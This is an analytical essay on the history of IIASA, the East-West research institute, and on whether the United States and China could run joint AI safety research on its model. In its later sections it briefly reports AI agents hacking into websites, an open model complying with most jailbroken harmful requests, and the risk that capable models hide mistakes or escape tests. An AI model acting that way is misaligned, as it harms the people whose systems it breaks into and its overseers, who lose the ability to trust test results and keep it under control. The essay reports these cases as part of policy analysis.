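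In 1987 Michael Kirby, a Canadian senator, prompted the Council to revise the schedule of contributions to match what members were actually paying. By then the American member was paying about half its dues, and most Eastern European members had cut their payments in Western currency in proportion. The revision spared the Council from declaring a superpower in default, but it also showed every member that a country could pay half its bill for several years and then have the bill reduced.

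### The charter, the other members and the advocates

Because IIASA was nongovernmental, its supporters could keep the American membership without the White House. One private academy could replace another as the American member by agreement with the Council, whereas in a treaty organization nobody else in the country would have been entitled to the seat after the government left.

The institute's nongovernmental form did not make the academies independent of their governments, however. The National Academy wanted to stay but left because the White House had asked it to and it depended on the government for the dues. McDonald omits this step when explaining that American membership survived the loss of government support because the institute was nongovernmental. Britain's membership ended despite the same legal form, because the replacement organization had no money.

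The other members contributed money and let the Americans pay late, pay less and choose their projects. A stricter Council could have lost the Americans within a year or two. The other members were lenient partly out of self-interest, because the institute would have been much less attractive to the Soviets without Americans. Western planners had likewise seen little point in an institute without Soviets.

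Individual advocates saved the institute at the two points where it was most likely to collapse. The American Academy became involved because Raiffa approached it, and the Soviet leadership had already decided to leave when Gvishiani intervened. Both men had helped to create IIASA, as had Maechling and Bundy. Ten years after the founding, they were still well connected and felt responsible for it. An institute that meets its first serious crisis after its founders have retired would need other people with the same access, and IIASA's member organizations had produced few.

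### Why the White House came back

By early 1989 the Council was losing patience with the American Academy, which was itself frustrated with the US government. Harvey Brooks of Harvard, who chaired the academy's committee for IIASA, asked for a high-level review of the government's policy. If the government did not agree by the end of the year to restore full support, the academy would give notice and leave.

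Brooks wrote to James Baker, the new secretary of state, in May. In August Baker's deputy, Lawrence Eagleburger, replied that the policy had not changed. The committee then turned to its contacts elsewhere in the State Department, in the White House science office, on the National Security Council and in Congress. By the end of October the National Security Council was leading a review, and a month later officials agreed that security was no longer a reason to stay out of the institute.

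The administration then found a use for IIASA in climate change. On November 6 and 7, 1989, more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands to discuss global warming. Nearly all of them wanted targets and timetables for cutting emissions, but the United States, Japan and, by some accounts, the Soviet Union did not. The American delegation argued that too little was known about how to make the cuts or what they would cost. Critics accused President George Bush of retreating from his campaign promises.

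Allan Bromley, Bush's science adviser, reported afterwards that no effective international body could supply this information. Bush told him to create something to fill the gap. The administration soon proposed three regional centres for research on climate change, and from the start officials seriously considered adapting IIASA into the centre for Europe and Africa. On December 28 Bromley telephoned Brooks to say that Bush was determined to take part in the institute and would try to find the money.

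McDonald credits the climate initiative, the lobbying and the fading of security fears together. The lobbying had already produced a review before the Noordwijk meeting, so climate policy did not bring IIASA to the White House's attention. But climate policy probably explains why Bush wanted more than a grudging end to the ban. His administration had just argued for more research before any commitment and needed somewhere to do it, and IIASA already had a building, a staff and members from both blocs.

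Support returned gradually. The government still refused to pay straight "dues", though Bromley said everything else was negotiable. Another grant summary on Grantome records that the State Department was still clearing a set of projects in April 1990. By May, Brooks had enough assurance to commit the academy to staying. Robert White, president of the National Academy of Engineering, agreed to succeed him only after Bromley personally assured him that funding would not be a problem. White worked in Washington and was not part of the group around Harvard that had run the American membership since 1983, which people called the "Cambridge mafia".

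The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' page *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992. By then, the American Academy had been raising private money for IIASA for about a decade. It remained the U.S. member until 2003, when the National Academies took the membership back.

### A new purpose and who chose it

The end of the Cold War removed the original reason for IIASA. The Council first considered whether to declare success and close the institute. All the members decided it was too valuable to lose, but they had different priorities for it. Japan was most interested in technological change, and many of the formerly communist countries in economic change. The Americans leaned towards the environment and wanted stronger links with Africa.

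The members agreed on "global change" because it could include all of these subjects. The phrase was about as broad as "modern societies" in the 1972 charter, and probably useful for the same reason. In June 1991 the Council adopted a ten-year plan, *Agenda for the Third Decade*, centred on global environmental and economic change.

The institute was better prepared for this than for most new subjects. In February 1978 it had organized a workshop on climate with the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency. IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026), a blog post, claims that this work, by forty authors from eleven countries, helped to prepare for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. The claim is plausible, but IIASA has an interest in making it, and the same post repeats the doubtful story of a direct computer link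 between Moscow and Washington. By 1989 IIASA had also spent years studying energy, agriculture and acid rain.

It is less clear how freely the Council chose its new purpose. Two American grant summaries on Grantome describe Bush's decision of December 1989 differently. According to the first, he had determined that IIASA "continues to do useful scientific work" and deserved continued support. According to the second, he had determined that its research "should be redirected towards issues of concern to the United States". The second summary also describes the American committee as instrumental in preparing the Council's plan.

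Peter de Janosi, who had coordinated much of the American lobbying, became the institute's director in August 1990 and negotiated the plan with the Council. The plan the Council adopted was built around the priorities the White House had named. McDonald says these American interests matched thinking in other member countries. That is believable, since other governments at Noordwijk cared at least as much about climate change, and the plan also included the economic questions that mattered in Eastern Europe. But IIASA's members knew that a plan Washington disliked would probably not bring American money back.

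In its later accounts, IIASA emphasizes a different reason for its survival. On its history page, it says it had shown the scientific benefits of bringing together different nationalities and disciplines. This gave members a reason to value the institute, but it does not explain why the United States returned when it did, since the country had seen the same work in the 1980s.

Once IIASA was no longer tied to the two blocs, it could admit members from anywhere. The Russian Academy of Sciences took over the Soviet seat after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Ukraine joined in 1994 and China in 2002. McDonald thought in 1998 that the institute already had to manage more diverse interests than during the Cold War. He suggested that the institute might have benefited from the two superpowers' dominance, because the world was arguably more politically stable during the Cold War than before or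 after it.

### War between two members

In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member country. IIASA's *Annual report 2022* (2023) describes the war as the largest disruption to a membership that political events had already made somewhat unstable. It also mentions a small decline in the number of member countries.

There is no public sign that the Council voted to suspend or expel the Russian academy, though it has the power to end memberships. The known cases in which it acted against a member concerned a country's support for the institute. It terminated French membership after years of declining support, and in 2017 it demoted India over unpaid dues. Removing a member for its government's conduct would have been new for the institute, whose members are formally not governments.

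The director general, Albert van Jaarsveld, spoke publicly instead. IIASA's *Pleas for peace* describes two letters that he signed. The first, from a United Nations network on sustainable development, condemned the invasion and called for a negotiated peace. Russian troops would leave, Ukraine would be neutral and international law would secure its territory, and no NATO troops or heavy weapons would replace the Russian forces. In the second, published in *Nature*, van Jaarsveld and the leaders of three other scientific bodies argued against cutting all ties with Russian science. They accepted that cooperation should stop wherever it had military implications. But they wrote that abandoning the rest would harm research on climate, food and health, and that an institution that lost its standing as a neutral broker would never recover it.

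The two letters are in tension. A director who proposes terms for ending a war has entered the political argument, and either side could reasonably question his neutrality. Many Western institutions had suspended all collaboration with Russia, and their case deserves weight, because normal relations with a state academy may help its government look less isolated. IIASA concedes that science diplomacy may do little about an immediate crisis but argues that contacts will be useful when the crisis ends, which nobody can yet test.

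In June 2022 the Council's chair, Michael Clegg, signed IIASA's *Vienna Statement on Science Diplomacy* (2022) with other speakers at an anniversary event. They signed as individuals, with a note in the statement that their signatures did not necessarily commit any institution. This allowed Clegg to take a position without asking the Russian and Ukrainian academies to vote on it. The disclaimer on IIASA's publications had long made the same distinction for its researchers.

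Research involving both Russia and Ukraine continued. IIASA joined an Austrian program that offered displaced Ukrainian scientists short research stays. After thirty years of Ukrainian membership, IIASA (2024) described joint work on Ukraine's forests, farming, water and energy. A study published in 2025 used data from the Russian internet company Yandex to measure how closely people in Moscow and St Petersburg followed social distancing during the pandemic. Institutional contact with Russia may have suffered more than research. IIASA's Russia page lists publications from 2026, but the latest event with a date in its title is a 2021 conference.

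Suspicion of Russian influence also returned. In May 2025 the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* reported that an individual had links to Pravfond, a foundation it described as a front for Russian activities abroad. IIASA responded in August with its *Official statement on recent media coverage in Der Standard* (2025), which pointed to its strict rules on conflicts of interest. The newspaper's allegation does not establish that anyone misused IIASA.

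### Members and money in 2026

IIASA had 19 member organizations at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They included organizations from Iran and Israel as well as from the four countries in the table.

| Country | Member organization | Member since | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Academy of Sciences | 1972, with another academy as member from 1983 to 2003 | Has supported IIASA with a five-year grant; an American is a vice chair of the Council |
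| Russia | Russian Academy of Sciences | 1972, as the Soviet Union | Keeps its seat on the Council |
| Ukraine | National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine | 1994 | Keeps its seat on the Council |
| China | National Natural Science Foundation of China | 2002 | Doubles its contribution from 2026 |

The institute has continued without many of its original members. Canada, France, Italy, Poland and Bulgaria have left, and only Slovakia remains from the former Czechoslovakia. Britain has returned through its national research funding agency, and India is a full member again. Brazil was a member from 2011 to 2024, according to IIASA. IIASA's *50, 50, 30* (2026) marks fifty years of Finnish and Swedish membership and thirty years of Norwegian membership. The old division of posts has also ended. A Japanese professor chairs the Council, and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a German climate scientist, is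 director general.

Its finances have changed even more. Members provided only 27 per cent of its €33.2 million income in 2025, while contracts and grants provided 71 per cent.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' contributions | €11.4 million | €8.9 million |
| Contracts and grants | €19.2 million | €23.7 million |
| Total income, including other sources | €31.7 million | €33.2 million |
| Deficit | €2.3 million | €0.4 million |

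Members' contributions fell by 22 per cent in one year, and staff accepted temporary individual savings to help stabilize the budget. The contracts prevented a much larger deficit. The European Commission and its agencies are prominent funders, and others include national ministries, United Nations agencies, companies and private foundations. This variety protects IIASA better than the dues of the 1970s did, because no single government can remove a fifth of its income by cancelling a membership. But most of the money now pays for particular projects, as American money did in the 1980s, so the director has less freedom to decide what the institute studies.

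IIASA's funders include some that would have surprised its founders, such as the Office of Naval Research Global, part of the American navy, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. Researchers at the institute now also study how a nuclear war would affect the world's food supply. In the 1980s, the founders' ban on strategic subjects had kept "nuclear winter" out of IIASA's programme.

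American membership again looks vulnerable to politics. In January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports IIASA researchers have contributed to for decades. Semafor's *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups* (2026) does not mention IIASA. A president cannot give up the American seat by leaving a treaty, because an academy holds it, but he could still cut off the funding, as Reagan did. According to the National Academies, the National Academy's committee for IIASA was still operating, and the institute's Council has called the five-year American grant "essential support".

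China is becoming more important to the institute at the same time. Schellnhuber has said China's larger contribution will help stabilize IIASA's finances. In late 2024 he visited Beijing and signed an agreement with Tsinghua University, which has since awarded him an honorary doctorate. IIASA has also renewed a partnership with Beihang University on a model for controlling air pollution. IIASA's leaders also visited Washington in 2024 and met officials from the White House science office and the National Science Foundation. If the American contribution fell while China's grew, critics in Washington could revive the old complaint about reciprocity, this time claiming that China gained too much.

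IIASA keeps a risk register, and in 2025 it again ranked disruption by outside financial and political decisions at the top.

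## Which AI safety research rival states could do openly together

### A proposal to copy IIASA

Anthony De Luca-Baratta, an intern at the think tank that publishes The National Interest, proposed in the magazine's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* that the two countries model joint AI safety research on IIASA. In the strongest version of his plan, the two governments would pay for an International AI Safety Institute, where leading researchers from around the world would study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In a weaker version, each government would fund safety research at home, and the researchers would meet at a yearly conference and cooperate informally.

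He expected officials to worry about spying, and replied that espionage and theft never became major problems at IIASA because it did only non-secret research. Alignment researchers also discuss most of their work in scientific journals, so a joint institute would hold few classified or proprietary results. The two countries could keep competing to build AI while they cooperated on alignment, and they would need very little trust to begin.

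De Luca-Baratta is too generous to IIASA. Reagan complained about a spying case there, but also about how much the Soviets were learning from open work. A no-secrets rule could not have resolved the second complaint, which also applies to AI.

Hardly anyone else has proposed IIASA as a model for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) uses CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion project, as models for a large "AI Safety Project". Castro's *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) points to the American and Soviet laboratories that worked together to secure nuclear material and prevent reactor accidents. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares today's meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists to the conferences that followed Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons.

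A CERN-style safety project would have its own computing power and access to leading developers' models, so it would have secrets to protect. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) therefore recommends that such a project restrict its membership carefully and have strong information security. IIASA's ban on secrets was meant to make these precautions unnecessary.

In January 2025 three American and three Chinese scientists published a commentary in *Nature* on the weakening of scientific ties between their countries. According to IIASA, they used its history to illustrate a "safe zone", where researchers from rival states can work together with less political interference. UC San Diego's *Being Tough on China is Bad for Science* says they recommended cooperating in fields such as polar science and cosmology, which they expected to cause less trouble than AI.

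Three of the six had explained the reasoning in an earlier article, *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology. They sorted fields by how much the two countries would gain from working together and how likely the work was to cause a political quarrel. They judged fundamental quantum physics rewarding and safe, and quantum encryption risky with little to gain. They wrote that AI now feeds hostility because states can use it for weapons and cyberespionage. But AI safety research, like quantum science, may have both safe and risky branches.

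### What could go wrong

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines areas of safety research separately and describes four dangers of cooperation. All 22 contributors give affiliations in Europe or North America, so a Chinese team might rank the dangers differently.

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It can also help a rival catch up, either through the results or through the people and equipment the rival gains access to. A country that believes it is ahead will worry about this most.

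The third danger is that the work may expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers can't estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's networks without knowing where those networks are weak. Finally, a partner may use the project to cause harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use or misusing computers that the other side has shared.

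IIASA's ban on confidential work protects against the third danger. It also reduces the fourth, because an open institute has less for a malicious partner to gain access to. The ban does little about the first two, since a published result can make AI more capable as easily as a secret one. De Luca-Baratta shows at most that a joint institute would have little to steal, and officials who accept that could still object to what the institute shared.

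### How a safety method can make AI more capable

Safety research can have the side effect of making AI models more capable, which researchers call a "capability externality". Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to behave as people want.

In RLHF, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give each answer a score. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

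P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score higher.

Nothing in the formula is specific to safety. The chatbot learns to give whatever answers people prefer, whether those are refusals to help with a crime, clear explanations or working code. A laboratory that improves the method to make its chatbot safer will probably also make it more useful, and a rival that learns the improved method can use it for either purpose. The gain in safety is also incomplete, because users can still get around the safeguards of models trained this way.

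This weakens the case for joint alignment research less than it may seem, because RLHF is a published method that Chinese developers can already read about. A joint project would mainly add practical knowledge, such as which details matter and which attempts failed. Colleagues who share an office pick up a lot of this knowledge, as scientists at IIASA did.

Many American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. A joint institute would therefore expand existing collaboration. How much a project would help a rival depends on the research method and on how far behind the rival is, so officials would have to judge each project separately.

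### Sorting four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas: verification, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. They thought rivals could share the first two more easily. They did not assess alignment methods, but sharing those methods carries the same dangers. The table covers verification, testing standards (one type of protocol), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and alignment.

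| Kind of work | Could it make AI more capable? | Could it expose secrets? | How could a partner cause harm? | Does it fit a no-secrets rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely | Little on paper, more when people examine real chips or data centres | By hiding a flaw that lets it cheat later | Yes for designs, no for inspections |
| Testing standards | Very unlikely | Little, if the standards stay general | By steering the standard to favour its own companies | Yes |
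| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Yes, through techniques that bring out a model's best performance | Often | By misusing access to models and test systems | Mostly no |
| Alignment methods | Sometimes, as with RLHF | Little for published work, more for work on unreleased models | By using the methods in harmful systems | Yes for published work, but the rule does not prevent capability gains |

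Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as that a company trained a model with no more than a certain amount of computing power. The check can be narrow, so it need not teach a rival how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others could see.

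Rivals also have good reason to develop these methods together, because a government that helped design a check has less cause to suspect that the other side rigged it. Joint work helped governments trust RAINS in the same way. A partner could still plant a flaw that lets it pass the check while breaking the rules. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the designs in public and paying outsiders to find faults, which would suit an institute run on IIASA's rules.

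Inspections would be harder to conduct openly. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and some proposed checks require detailed knowledge of the chips. An open institute could design and test inspection methods on ordinary equipment, but the governments would have to arrange inspections of sensitive sites themselves.

The main weakness of verification research is that there may be no treaty to verify for some time. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". However, verification methods are still at an early stage, and governments that wait for a treaty before starting the research may be unable to check compliance. During the Cold War, the Americans and Soviets tested ways of verifying nuclear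 limits in a Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control.

Testing standards are easier to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. They also need fewer agreements between governments. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes nontechnical subjects, including frameworks for managing risk and definitions of dangerous behaviour, as less likely than technical ones to speed up Chinese AI development. Before a November 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

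American and Chinese researchers have already shown that they can agree on terms and on what to study, which is easier than running an experiment together. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student essay from 2026, describes a glossary of AI terms that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing published in 2024 and have since updated. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, signed a list of priorities for AI safety research drawn up in Singapore.

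But countries and companies try to shape standards to their own advantage, and a widely adopted standard can spread a bias just as widely. China might also hesitate to join a group made up mostly of American allies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) therefore suggests that the American safety institute could work directly with a Chinese counterpart.

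The two governments' clearest common interest is in guarding against dangerous capabilities. Hass and Chan discuss in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* how terrorists or criminals could use AI to attack either country's infrastructure or to develop biological weapons. But researchers who test for these capabilities have to get the most out of a model, and what they learn can improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and which developers then built into some of their products. A government that wanted a dangerous capability could also use a reliable score for it to track its own progress. Testers may also need knowledge that their government keeps secret to judge whether an answer about weapons or cyberattacks is correct.

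An open institute should therefore leave these evaluations out, even though both sides want the results. It could still study how to make tests reliable, because lessons from testing harmless subjects would partly carry over to dangerous ones.

Alignment research covers too many techniques to be judged safe or unsafe to share as a whole. A better explanation of why a model gives false answers may help everyone, while a new training method may mainly make models more useful. IIASA's founders could exclude strategic research by subject, but an alignment institute would also have to judge how else people might use a result, which reviewers could not always foresee. A project is probably safer to share the further it is from a ready-to-use training method.

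### A joint study of whether tests can be trusted

A study of how reliable safety tests are would fit these limits if it used only openly released models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own computers, so neither side would need the other's permission to use it. Any team could also repeat the work.

Tests also cause disputes. In 2025 American government researchers reported that R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The wording of the requests is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to doubt a rival government's figures. A joint team could measure how much such results depend on the requests, the language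 and the people running the test.

Bucknall and colleagues list false and biased content among the less sensitive subjects for testing. An American and a Chinese team could test the same open model for false statements, using everyday questions about medicine, geography and household safety. They would avoid politics, because they would not agree on a correct answer about Taiwan.

The teams use four sets of 400 questions each. Two sets, one in English and one in Chinese, have been on the internet for years. The teams write the other two together and keep them offline during the study. Each team runs all four sets on its own computers, using free testing software such as Inspect, which comes from Britain's AI Safety Institute. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of answers that contain no false statement.

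| Questions | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| English, already public | 85 | 84 |
| English, new | 76 | 75 |
| Chinese, already public | 74 | 75 |
| Chinese, new | 73 | 72 |

The two teams' results never differ by more than one point, so it hardly matters who runs the test. The choice of questions matters much more. If a share p of the answers to n questions are good, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), about 2 percentage points here. When the teams compare results from two separate sets of questions, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 6 points.

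In English, the model scored 9 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. Some of the public questions may have been in its training data, or the new ones may be harder. To find out, the teams could test an older model, trained before the public questions appeared, on both sets. If it scored about the same on both, the new questions would not be harder, and the first model would probably have learned some of the public ones in training.

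The results would also correct the impression, created by the public questions, that the model is much less truthful in Chinese than in English. On those questions, the American team found the model 11 points worse in Chinese. On the new questions the gap was only 3 points, which could be chance.

The teams could publish the software, the scores, the model's answers and the disagreements between graders. They would have to hold back the new questions until the study ended, because a developer could train a model on them. This would be a small exception to IIASA's openness. Once the teams published the questions, the next study would need new ones.

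Other material would have to stay out altogether:

- any model that its developer has not released
- techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks
- details of either side's chips, data centres or security
- software from the other team that nobody has inspected

The researchers would still face political risks. The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* quotes a complaint that co-authorship now counts as "equivalent to capability transfer". An American scientist might therefore turn down the project even if every part of it was public. The two countries' main science agreement, renewed shortly before Trump returned to office in 2025, covers only basic science and excludes sensitive subjects. A study of test reliability might qualify, but the scientists would need to confirm that before they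 started.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Such a study would miss anything that occurs only in models the public cannot inspect. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit serious risks. In a 2024 international agreement, 13 more developers promised to publish their own by the French AI summit in February 2025. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments. These documents mostly describe what the companies plan to do, but outside researchers also need to know what has gone wrong.

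Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that leading American and Chinese companies were not providing the information the two governments would need for their planned channel on AI incidents. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. The accord that leading American companies signed with the White House in September 2026 did not require them to report to regulators either. In China, the internet regulator has ordered safety tests and safeguards against loss of control, but responsibility for AI is spread across several agencies.

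This evidence is about reporting to governments, but a company can also publish a finding without being legally required to. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. But when companies decide what to disclose, outsiders cannot tell how typical the published cases are. Even the best-informed scientists at a joint institute would know less than the companies about the most capable systems.

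There is a good case for starting with open models. Researchers can study how such a model works inside, retrain it and check one another's work, which companies rarely allow with their best models. Criminals can also download open models, so testing these models reveals some of the risks that people already face. If two governments cannot agree on how to test a model that anyone can download, they are unlikely to agree on how to test a secret one.

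Some dangers, however, may appear only in more capable models. A weak model may be unable to hide its mistakes or escape from a test, while a stronger one might succeed. A test that works well on the weak model could then give false reassurance about the stronger one. An institute limited to open models might spend years on problems that the laboratories no longer face, and governments might cite its work as proof that they were dealing with the more urgent ones.

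One way round this is for the joint team to develop tests on open models, which each country would then run on its own unreleased systems without sharing those systems. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. Both countries would benefit from better tests even if they never exchanged results.

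Rival states could also exchange limited results, much as the Soviet Union reported the sulphur crossing its border without showing where its factories were. A laboratory might say only whether a model had passed an agreed test. The other side would have to trust that the laboratory had run the test on the right model and had not left out failures. Bucknall and colleagues list audits that outsiders could check among the verification methods rivals might develop together. An open institute could work on such audits without seeing any unreleased models.

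## Whether an AI safety institute could be founded and kept alive on IIASA's terms

### Official talks in 2026

A joint institute would have to grow out of very new official contacts. Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, promised a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

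Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both as the seventh result of the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In both texts the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither text mentions joint research.

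Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They announced no major breakthrough but, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, pledged more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this.

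The incident channel is just as vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments also promised another session of the AI dialogue in November, but neither appears to have confirmed by early December that it took place.

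### What researchers have kept going

Unofficial contacts began earlier. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, with money from two private foundations. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West for five sessions, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including copying itself without human control and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai session in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

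The China Focus essay that describes these meetings argues that research cooperation intensified after Trump returned to office in January 2025, while policy cooperation collapsed. It attributes the difference partly to funding. Private foundations paid for the AI dialogues, so no government could cancel them, whereas American and Chinese work on climate change depended on the two countries' leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew his support.

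The evidence that the dialogues have survived is stronger than the evidence that they have grown. The essay reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held twelve rounds and survived two changes of American president, but the documents it cites date from 2024, before the second change. The partners were still working together in January 2026, however, when they updated their joint glossary. Five scientific sessions in about two and a half years is a steady pace, but the essay doesn't show that the pace increased. It also stresses the personal networks that hold the field together, and names five people who passed through an Oxford research centre on AI governance. Four of them went on to American or British organizations and only one to Beijing.

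Most of what the essay counts as research is also discussion. It lists dialogues, a glossary, joint statements and a workshop comparing regulations, but no experiment that American and Chinese teams ran together. Co-authored papers, which Bucknall and colleagues counted, are better evidence of joint research.

Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, gave a less hopeful account in September 2026, writing that opportunities for direct contact between Chinese and American researchers had become "increasingly limited". Both accounts could be right if a small group of well-known experts kept meeting while other researchers met less often, but neither includes figures that would show this.

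The essay said that the two governments had no framework for cooperating on AI and might not create one under Trump, but they created one within months. The new dialogue came out of summits and trade talks, and there is no public evidence that the researchers' meetings led to it. Those meetings may still have made the officials' work easier, because they had already raised many of the technical issues.

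China also has a newer body for such contacts, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. As of June 2025 the association did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its leaders said they had the government's support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

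### IIASA's conditions today

The table compares the conditions that helped IIASA's founders with those of late 2026.

| Condition | IIASA, 1966–1972 | A joint AI safety institute, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backing from both leaders | Johnson and Kosygin supported the project, and Nixon let it continue | Trump and Xi support a dialogue, but neither has publicly backed a joint institute |
| Trusted negotiators | Gvishiani, Zuckerman and Raiffa stayed for years | Trade officials who also negotiate over tariffs |
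| Bodies able to hold membership | Mostly national academies | The same kinds of bodies exist and already belong to IIASA |
| Neutral host | Austria offered a palace and tax exemptions | Singapore is a plausible candidate, but American chip controls would complicate it |
| Third-country members | Six Western and four Eastern | Many possible members, but no two matching blocs |
| Steady money | Regular dues, mostly from governments | Private grants for dialogues, with no regular public funding for an institute |
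| Recruitable scientists | Academies, universities and companies could lend people for fixed terms | Companies employ many of the leading experts, and some researchers fear the consequences of taking part |

Trump and Xi's support is largely personal. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, so an institute that took longer to negotiate would need his successor's consent. The IIASA negotiations survived a change of president because continuing them required very little of Nixon. Trump also says he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, but an institute that only does research would not regulate anything, and its supporters could tell him so.

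Citing Reuters, Fudan University reports that American and Chinese trade teams are the main coordinators on AI issues and that their regular meetings give the AI talks a fairly stable channel. But AI safety could then be traded for concessions on chips or tariffs. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, has suggested handling chip exports in separate meetings. That would be difficult because Bessent's department helped draft the latest American restrictions on China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times. The trade truce behind these meetings also runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

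Bundy was useful because he could explore ideas without speaking for his government. The people who run the unofficial dialogues could do this today. Several leaders of the Chinese association have the necessary connections, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. But connections don't by themselves give someone the authority to bargain for a government. IIASA's negotiators confirmed that they had this authority even when they called a meeting informal.

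Membership is the easiest condition to meet. The American National Academy of Sciences and the National Natural Science Foundation of China both belong to IIASA, so they already know how such membership works. They would also be simpler to pair than the two countries' specialist AI bodies. The American AI safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, is a government agency, so its membership would make a new institute partly governmental. The Chinese association's members include a state centre that provides testing services to the military industry, which could alarm American officials. An academy would avoid these problems but may know less about AI, much as the Royal Society was a poor partner for systems analysis.

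Other countries would have reasons to join, since many use American and Chinese models but have little influence over either country's companies. But the membership could not copy IIASA's, in which the Soviet Union could rely on its allies' votes for a veto, because China has no such group of allied academies. A new charter could instead require both the American and the Chinese member to approve major decisions. Either could then block the budget, so the director would need money already in hand and control over hiring.

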